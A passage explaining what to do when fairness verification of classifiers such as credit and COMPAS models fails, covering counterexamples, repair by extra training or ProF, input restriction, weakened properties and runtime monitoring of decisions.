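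Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs. The competition now requires a counterexample's inputs to meet the stated conditions exactly. If inputs could miss the conditions by a small tolerance, one tool could correctly prove a property while another reported a "violation" from an input just outside the permitted range.

### When verification fails

A counterexample proves that the model violates the property but does not show how often. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that ordinary verifiers return a single counterexample and give little insight into where else a property fails. If the violations are confined to a few unusual inputs, excluding those inputs may be enough, but if they are spread across the whole input range, the model needs repair or replacement.

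One way to repair a model is to train it further on copies of people's records with the sensitive attribute changed. Ma and colleagues tested this on networks for four datasets. Among 100 chosen people per test, the extra training reduced the average share who could receive a different class from 9.2% to 3.6%. The best earlier repair method they compared left an average of 2.8%. For sex in the German credit data, however, the share rose from 3% to 7% after the extra training, and one automated search found 5.8 times as many discriminatory inputs as before.

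ProF, their own method, brought this share to zero in 18 seconds on average, but its effect on other people varied. When both race and age were treated as sensitive in the COMPAS data, the share of the whole dataset whose class could change fell from 55.5% to 3.7%, which is still more than 200 of the 6,172 people. The repair also changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply and the repaired model has to go through the acceptance procedure again.

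Another option is to restrict the inputs. If a verifier proves the property for incomes up to $100,000 but finds violations above that, a lender can use the model for those incomes and have staff decide the other cases, as long as the program enforces the limit.

If the verifier proves the property separately for two ranges of inputs, an input in one range can still conflict with an input in the other. Excluding a band wider than ε between the ranges prevents these conflicts, and the band works like a rejection class.

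The organisation can also weaken the property, for example by raising the confidence threshold in Athavale and colleagues' definition, as long as the system discards answers below the new threshold. The organisation should then report that the model failed the original requirement.

If no useful proof is available, an organisation can monitor the model's decisions. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) studies programs that compare each new decision with earlier ones and report conflicts between similar inputs. The simplest version compares each new decision with every stored one, which the paper found too slow for many of its tests. If the program withholds conflicting decisions instead of reporting them, no two issued decisions conflict, whatever the model's weights are. However, an applicant may then have to wait for a decision that a similar, earlier applicant received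 immediately.
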